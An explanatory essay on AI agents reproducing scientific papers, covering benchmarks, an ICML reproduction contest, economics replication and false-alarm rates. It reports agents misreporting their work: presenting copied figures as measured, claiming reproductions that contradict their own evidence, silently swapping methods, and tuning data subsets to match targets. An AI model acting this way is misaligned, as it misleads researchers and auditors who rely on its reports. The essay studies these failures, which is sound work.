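The agents' instructions encouraged them to use the authors' data and precomputed files, so using a released file is not always dishonest. Under the grading rules, an agent that says its number came from such a file can therefore score up to 4, while one that presents the number as its own measurement scores zero. Neither counts as a reproduction, because the stored number would be the same even if the paper were wrong.

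Nine runs out of 400 is a low rate compared with Baek and Pradel's test without a judge, where 21 of 60 scripts copied. RECLAIM's agents knew about the audit, which may have discouraged copying. Because each run has only one label, the nine may not include every run that copied something.

AutoMat has a related label, circular reasoning, for agents that typed in values from the paper or tuned their settings until the result matched. The label applied to 4 to 19 of the 85 attempts, depending on the agent. Huang and colleagues do not separate copying from tuning.

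### A real measurement of the wrong thing

In 84 of the RECLAIM runs, the agent's main fault was running a different experiment or using the wrong model, dataset or scale. Many of these runs produced genuine measurements. If a measurement happens to be near the target, the agent can report success and point to real logs.

One paper proposes a way to find short routes through thousands of points and reports that, with a certain option turned off, its routes are 3.25% longer than the best known ones. The released script has a common bug that makes it read the word "False" as true, so the option stayed on. Qwen3.6-27B noticed that it got 2.86% with either setting and correctly identified the bug. One step later, it wrote that it was running with the option off. Its final report claimed a reproduction at 2.86%, the paper's figure with the option on.

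The auditor gave this run 6 out of 10, a partial reproduction, although under the grading rules a report whose verdict contradicts its evidence should score zero. The transcript contains both the correct diagnosis and the false statement, so it is hard to tell whether the agent misled its reader or was confused.

Muse Spark 1.2 made a more deliberate substitution. It had to implement a training method from a paper that came without code. In a short test, its version of the paper's update rule reached 11.8% accuracy, while a standard optimiser reached 83.3%. The agent used the standard optimiser for its main result and got 89.3%, compared with the paper's 79.0%. It then reported a successful reproduction. The auditor disqualified the run because the agent had trained the kind of model that the paper presents as inferior. The report named the optimiser, so a careful reader could have noticed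 the change, but someone who read only the verdict would have been misled.

In AutoMat, one run of this kind passed. The claim was that a model predicts the phases of certain alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 for temperatures between 1,250 and 1,450. The agent did not know which of the 35 columns in the data held the temperature. It picked the wrong one, tried several ranges of values and kept the range whose accuracy, 0.8894, came closest to 0.89.

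The agent loaded the right model and calculated accuracy correctly, but its subset of the data had no clear connection with temperature. This is a form of specification search. The second model gave the run full marks for the accuracy of its result and 2 out of 5 for scientific rigour. The overall score was 4, so the run counts towards the agent's success rate. Tracing the number to a command would not have exposed the problem, because the command printed 0.8894. An auditor also has to check how the agent chose the data and how many alternatives it tried.

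### Honest error

Some agents have no sign that their result is wrong. In one PRBench task, the agent left out a step that reorders data before a Fourier transform. This shifted a simulated laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the time window the task asked for, and left almost no signal in the output. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced a full set of equations with a simplified version. It got the overall binding energies roughly right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, and the benchmark allowed an error of only 0.5 MeV.

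Qiu and colleagues describe mistakes in turning formulas into code as the most widespread kind of failure, though they do not count them. The faulty code often runs to the end without an error message. An agent that then reports success makes a false claim without meaning to deceive.

The agent may still have been careless. The most common agent fault in RECLAIM, found in 63 runs, was rewriting a method without checking any part of it against the paper. In one of these runs, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of a paper's baseline and got 54.2% accuracy, where the paper reports 61.4%. That gap was a clear sign of a fault in the agent's code, but the agent kept building on the same code and finished 25 points below the target.

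The 76 runs in which an agent ran the right experiment but missed the target are better examples of honest failure, at least where the agent reported the miss. An agent that overstates its results in some runs can still report a failure accurately in another. MiniMax-M2.7, which made many unconfirmed claims overall, got 39% on a set of arithmetic problems where the paper reports about 46%. It reported the 39% as measured and called the result partial, and the auditor agreed.

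### Stopping with most of the budget left

RECLAIM's agents rarely ran out of computing time. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. For the most demanding papers, where the allowance was 96 GPU-hours, the agents used 6.2% of that allowance and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

These percentages are low partly because the allowances were generous. Salunkhe and colleagues granted 10,208 GPU-hours in total, although they estimated that the experiments needed about 4,600. But the agents used only 1,888 hours, about 41% of the estimated need, so many of them must have stopped before finishing the full experiment.

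An agent that stops early can be dishonest about why it stopped. In 13 runs, the agent spent its time reading, downloading and testing but never launched the experiment. In these runs, the agent typically estimated that the experiment would fit its budget. If it then blamed a lack of computing time, it would be admitting failure but giving a false reason. Salunkhe and colleagues do not report what reasons the agents gave in these 13 runs.

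Huang and colleagues describe two agents that wrongly concluded that a task was impossible. One needed input files for a simulation of bromine moving through a crystal. It noticed that the package contained files for a different process, but gave up after less than nine minutes, although it had up to 72 hours and could have tried to build the missing files. The other needed standard data files for three elements. The bromine file was version 1.4, and the agent assumed that the other two were as well, so it searched for versions that did not exist and reported, probably sincerely, that the files were unavailable.

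### Why feasible papers leave a gap

In all three reproduction benchmarks, the researchers tried to choose papers whose results an agent could obtain. The physicists behind PRBench reproduced every result first. Huang and colleagues worked with the papers' original authors to select claims thought to be reproducible. Salunkhe and colleagues checked by hand that the necessary materials were accessible but did not repeat the experiments, so RECLAIM may contain a few impossible targets that no one has identified.

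The false reports in these benchmarks therefore mostly come from agents that failed at possible tasks. When a paper's number cannot be reproduced, an agent might be more likely to invent a result, or it might admit failure more readily because the obstacle is plain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not test whether agents can recognise a claim that cannot be reproduced.

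RECLAIM contains some broken code that its authors did not plant. In one package, the training script never passed on a setting of 0.9, so the program silently used 0.5 instead. Muse Spark 1.2 found and corrected the fault, and it listed every change in its report. It averaged 98.90 over five runs, compared with 98.89 in the paper. Because the agent could repair this fault and still succeed, it lost nothing by reporting honestly.

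Another paper proposes a change to the internal scaling of a language model and reports a perplexity of 25.76 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). The released code never applied the change, because the option that turns it on had been renamed and the capital and small letters did not match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found this by comparing the code with an earlier copy in the paper's supplement. It corrected two lines, disclosed the repair and got 24.93, which the auditor accepted. The agent also trained the model without the proposed change and got 25.07. Since this is also within 5% of the published figure, a grader that checked only the number would have passed a run with the paper's method switched off.

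## Large reproduction campaigns and the problem of false alarms

In 2026, several groups had agents try to reproduce large numbers of published papers that nobody had verified. If an agent reports that one of these papers fails, either the paper or the agent may be at fault, and there is no answer key to check against. A false alarm in a benchmark lowers the agent's score, but in one of these campaigns it can damage the reputation of an author whose paper was sound.

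### Thousands of logbooks on ICML papers

The contest that paid as much for a falsification as for a reproduction also had the most participants of these campaigns. According to a summary of Abid's post, 1,221 people published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. The logbooks covered 35,908 claims, or about five each. That total probably counts many claims more than once, because several people often worked on the same paper.

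The organisers' instructions were meant to keep readers from mistaking weak evidence for strong. Hugging Face's guide told agents to run at least one substantial experiment on a cloud machine wherever feasible, and to record its scale relative to the paper's. Besides the label on toy versions and the statement of what had prevented a full test, each logbook needed a table comparing the attempt's scope, hardware, computing time and cost with those of a full-scale one. A logging tool saved every command and its output. If a logbook follows these rules, readers can see whether a claim failed in the real experiment or only in a smaller version.

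Other rules made failures harder to interpret. Hugging Face let participants replace a paper's language model with an open model of a similar class and still count the result as a full reproduction, if the original model was not the paper's own contribution and the logbook documented the change. This saved participants from paying for commercial models. But if a claim fails with the substitute, it may be false, or it may hold only for the original model. Participants could also earn points without publishing their agent's full session record, which leaves an auditor less to check.

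Computing power was limited too. The organisers had 750 allocations of computing credit to give out, and Hugging Face announced on 17 July, two days after the start, that none were left. At least 471 participants therefore had to pay for their own computing or use what they already had.

The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. In 266 papers, or 12%, the agents reproduced everything. Roughly 510 papers, or 23%, had at least one falsified or contested claim. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. If those 242 are among the 510, almost half of the papers with a negative finding also had a team that found the opposite. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because materials were missing or the test was too small.

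Some of the negative findings were correct. The confirmed problems include a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between a paper's theory and its code. In another paper, padding tokens (filler that brings texts to equal length) distorted the evaluation. The organisers contacted authors, who confirmed several findings and began to correct their papers.

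Others failed the organisers' recheck. We do not know how many, so the 23% cannot be used to estimate how many papers are unsound. It also does not represent the whole conference, because participants picked their own papers and had good reason to pick ones that were cheap to test.

### Opposite verdicts on the same claim

A commenter on ProCreations' post rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files and found 405 claims across 240 papers that had both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. The same model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. Of the 267 claims with a "falsified" verdict for ProCreations, 142 had a "verified" verdict in someone else's logbook.

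In one of these disputes, the claim was a theory paper's corollary, which covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 different widths and found that a point the corollary describes was a local maximum, which contradicts the corollary. Another participant, AceVikings, tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths. AceVikings also tried 0.66, got a result that did not fit, and attributed this to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks.

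ProCreations had the better evidence, because a single counterexample refutes a general statement even if a handful of other cases agree with it. AceVikings' logbook resembles false success but is less serious, because it included the result that did not fit. An attentive reader could have found that result, but not from the "verified" label.

The commenter concluded that "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper". The judge had assessed whether each logbook's evidence supported its own conclusion, and two logbooks with different experiments can both pass that test even if their verdicts conflict. But unless the claim is ambiguous, one of the two verdicts must be wrong about the paper. Such errors show up only when a second person tests the same claim, so a verdict may be uncontradicted only because nobody has retested it.

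### Discrepancies in most economics articles

Economics offers better material for a campaign because its leading journals have required replication packages for years. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, collected every available package for articles published since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general journals. Their workflow tries to repeat the original calculations, compares the output with the published numbers and flags any discrepancies. It flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix for 3,460 of the 4,452 packages (78%).

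This figure isn't directly comparable with the 85% of results that Brodeur's human teams reproduced, because it counts flagged articles and theirs counts individual results. An economics article with its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers, and one mismatch is enough for a flag. If an article has 300 numbers and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of not matching, the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, which is also 78%. So a corpus in which 99.5% of the numbers reproduce could produce the same figure.

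A flag may therefore point to anything from a rounding slip in an appendix to a wrong main result, or to a mistake by the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues treat a successful reproduction as evidence that the workflow has understood the authors' code, and by the same reasoning a discrepancy may suggest that it has not. They do not say in their abstract or introduction how many of the flags a person confirmed. They also note that the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles and that the numbers are provisional, especially for appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

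The same project tested how far results depend on a few observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. These articles still reproduced, because the workflow got the published number before it removed anything. The change also doesn't always matter, since an estimate close to zero can double or change sign after a tiny absolute shift, and an author who reported it as "no effect" would still be right. But a reader would want to know if dropping one school from the tutoring data turned 0.18 into −0.01.

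### AuditOwl and its human ratings

AuditOwl is the only system here whose flags were graded by a group of outside researchers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the conference. An agent reads a paper's code and checks the paper's claims against it. A separate pass then tries to refute each finding, and AuditOwl reports only the findings that survive.

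It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Most concerned incomplete code or differences between the method described in the paper and the one in the code. Each finding cites the places in the paper and the code where a reader can check it, and about half include a small test program that the agent wrote.

Eleven machine-learning researchers rated 120 findings from 30 papers. They judged 2 (1.7%) to be incorrect and 12 (10.0%) to be either incorrect or trivial. If the findings are independent, the true rate of incorrect ones could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%, and even 6% is low for an automated system.

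Small error rates add up, however, when there are many findings against a paper. The median paper had seven. If each has a 1.7% chance of being incorrect, about 11% of papers with seven findings would have at least one incorrect finding. About half would have at least one that was incorrect or trivial. An author who receives an AuditOwl report should therefore expect most findings to be correct but still check each one.

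The ratings also apply to modest claims, such as "The repository has no script for the second experiment." A rater can confirm this in minutes by checking the files, but it does not mean that the experiment came out differently from what was reported. AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. That is a serious gap in the record, but many of the untraceable results in the other 92% may be correct. The ratings also cannot show how many real problems AuditOwl missed, because the researchers rated only what it had found.

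### How many flags are right

A fairly accurate agent can still produce a list of suspect papers on which nearly half the entries are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers are unsound, and the agent flags 80% of the unsound papers and 15% of the sound ones. It then flags 160 unsound papers and 120 sound ones. The agent has judged 84% of all the papers correctly, but organisers who contact every flagged paper's authors will be mistaken about 120 of the 280 papers, or 43%.

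In general, if b is the share of papers that are unsound, d the share of those that the agent flags, and a the share of sound papers that it flags, then the proportion of flags that are right is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × a).

The table keeps d at 80% and varies the other two.

| Unsound papers (b) | 5% of sound papers flagged | 15% flagged | 35% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 61% | 35% | 18% |
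| 20% | 80% | 57% | 36% |
| 37% | 90% | 76% | 57% |

The lowest and highest values of b come from psychology. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 67 human teams that tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from one journal. The teams could not reproduce 9.0% of the articles from the authors' final dataset. The figure rose to 37.3% when they started from the raw data, because they often could not reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and built their sample. A correct paper can leave its data cleaning undocumented, so neither figure is strictly a rate of unsound papers. But the figures show that both the expected number of failures and the meaning of a flag depend heavily on whether the agent starts from the final dataset or the raw data.

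The 35% in the last column is roughly the rate at which PaperRepro failed sound papers on REPRO-Bench. If an agent with that false alarm rate checked articles as sound as those from *Psychological Science* with their final datasets, about four out of five papers it flagged would be sound.

Running a second agent on each flagged paper may reduce false alarms. If the two agents make mistakes independently, both will flag 128 of the 200 unsound papers and only 18 of the 800 sound ones, which raises the share of correct flags from 57% to 88%. However, the number of unsound papers missed also rises, from 40 to 72.

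But agents' mistakes are often not independent. Suppose 80 of the 800 sound papers describe their methods so vaguely that any agent gets them wrong, and the other 40 false alarms are random errors. A second run removes nearly all of the random errors but none of the 80. Only 61% of the papers flagged by both runs are then flagged correctly, hardly better than after one run. A second check is more useful if it comes from a different model with different instructions, and more useful still if it comes from a person who can ask the authors what they did.

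Counting a paper as suspect when any agent flags it has the opposite effect. The ICML papers had about three logbooks each. If three independent agents with the error rates above each tried every paper, 39% of the sound papers would get at least one flag, and only 39% of all flagged papers would be unsound. The contest's agents must have raised fewer false alarms than that, because only 23% of the papers had a falsified or contested claim. Still, the share of papers with at least one negative verdict rises with the number of attempts, even if the papers are no worse.

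The same arithmetic applies to the economics flags. If 20% of the 4,452 articles were unsound and the workflow flagged every one of them, unsound articles would make up only about a quarter of the 3,460 flagged. The workflow would have flagged the rest over minor discrepancies or by mistake.

### Random variation and hardware

An investigator checking a flag has to rule out the reasons a careful attempt to reproduce a sound paper can miss the published number. In machine learning, the most common reason is chance. Training a network starts from random values, and different starting values (seeds) give different results.

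Suppose a paper reports the accuracy from one training run, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An agent that repeats the experiment once, without error, will get a result more than 2 points from the published one about 16% of the time. Averaging five runs lowers this to about 7%. More runs can't lower it much further, because the published number also came from a single run. If the paper instead reports the best of five seeds, the agent's average will typically fall short by about 1.2 points. The published result is then real, but it overstates how well the method usually works.

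Small test sets add further noise. In one contest logbook, JIghomena ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten problems from a mathematics benchmark, and it solved 30%. In another, JIghomena ran it on five problems from the same benchmark, and it solved 80%. Scores on so few problems can easily differ that much by luck.

Repeated runs of an agent also differ in ways unrelated to the experiment. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs on four papers in which the agent had to turn each paper's claims into a list of targets. The agent matched all 158 recorded targets, but it divided the same paper into different targets from run to run and came closer to the published numbers in some runs than in others. A result such as "60% of the claims reproduced" can therefore change because the agent counted the claims differently. The ICML organisers avoided this problem by fixing each paper's list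 of claims in advance.

Hardware matters most when the claim is about speed or memory, since a method that is twice as fast on one processor may have no advantage on another. It can also affect accuracy, because processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, and those differences can grow over thousands of training steps. As a control, the agent can also run the paper's baseline on the same machine. If it gets the published baseline result, the machine is a less likely explanation when the new method falls short. This control could help explain misses like those in RECLAIM's 76 faithful runs.

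A regression on a fixed dataset doesn't depend on this kind of luck. If the tutoring script prints 0.12 once, it should print 0.12 on every rerun, so anyone explaining the gap from 0.18 has to look for a difference in the data, the code or the software version.

### Where to set the tolerance

Whether a study passes a reproduction check depends on how large a difference from the original result is allowed. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed published studies, and the researchers compared the resulting effect sizes with the originals. The pass rate was 24% with a tolerance of 0.05 in standardised units and 50% with a tolerance of 0.20. Some reanalyses used data from later replications instead of the original data, so some of the mismatches may reflect real differences between samples.

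For the tutoring paper, a result of 0.12 is 0.06 below the published 0.18, so it fails the narrow tolerance test and passes the wide one. The wide test would also accept −0.02, which would mean that tutoring slightly lowered test scores.

The right tolerance depends on the paper. When the agent reruns a paper's regression on the original data, any difference beyond rounding needs an explanation. When it trains a network, the tolerance should reflect how much the result varies between seeds, which the agent can measure if it has the budget for several runs. The investigator should choose the tolerance before seeing the result, because someone who chooses it afterwards can count almost any near miss as a success or a failure.

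### Vague methods

An agent that rewrites an analysis from a paper's text can get a different number from the published one even when the paper is sound. When the three best agents rewrote analyses from the 48 papers in Kohler and colleagues' study, all known to reproduce, their coefficients had the same sign as the published ones more than 85% of the time and fell within the published 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time.

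This is impressive for a system that starts from a written description, but it would be dangerous as a test of papers. Someone who treated every coefficient outside the interval as a failed result could wrongly reject up to three in ten coefficients. The interval is also a generous standard, because it allows for variation between samples and these agents used the original sample.

The outcome depended on the software running the model as well as on the model itself. GPT-5.4 did best in OpenCode, one of several programs that give a model tools and return the results to it, and worse in OpenAI's own Codex program. A paper could therefore pass or fail because of the program used to run the agent.

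An agent can separate a vague paper from a false one by trying every reasonable reading of the method and reporting all the estimates. Suppose the tutoring paper excludes pupils with "poor attendance" but gives no cut-off. The agent could try cut-offs of 50%, 70% and 90% of sessions. If the estimates are 0.11, 0.14 and 0.18, the published 0.18 is attainable and the paper's fault is that it omits the cut-off. If no reading gives more than 0.13, the case against the paper is much stronger. The agent would run the same analyses in a specification search, which is misleading only if it reports the 0.18 and leaves out the others.

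### Reduced scale

Few participants in a campaign have the resources to repeat a large experiment in full, so many test a smaller version. Negative results from these tests are weak evidence against the paper. If a training method helps only large models, or only after many steps, a short run on a small model would show no benefit even though the paper is right.

A small test can also hide a real fault. Some of the problems that the ICML organisers confirmed were counterexamples that appeared only late in an experiment, so agents that stopped early had missed them. Reduced scale therefore leads to unjustified passes as well as false alarms, and positive results need the "toy" label as much as negative ones do.

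An agent can check its code by testing a prediction that should hold at the smaller scale. Many papers include results for several model sizes. If the agent matches the published result for the smallest model, its code is probably right, and a failure at the next size up is stronger evidence of a problem in the paper. If it can't match the smallest model's result, it should look for errors in its own code before doubting the paper.

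### Falsifications that need no experiment

Some flags avoid all of these difficulties because they are based on the authors' own numbers. In ProCreations' *Reproduction logbook*, the agent checked a paper's claim that a reward that takes account of a model's reasoning steps reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning compared with rewarding only the final answer. In the authors' released results for their hardest tests, the rate of shortcuts fell from 0.460 to 0.380 and 0.250, but the share of problems that the model solved within 128 tries also fell, from 0.428 to 0.031 and 0.007. ProCreations marked this claim as falsified and the paper's other five as verified.

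Seeds, hardware and computing budgets cannot explain that mismatch, since the agent could find it without training anything. Anyone can check it in a few minutes. People could still dispute what the claim means. If the authors meant it to apply to their tests on average, one table from the hardest tests does not refute it, and the fair next step is to ask them.
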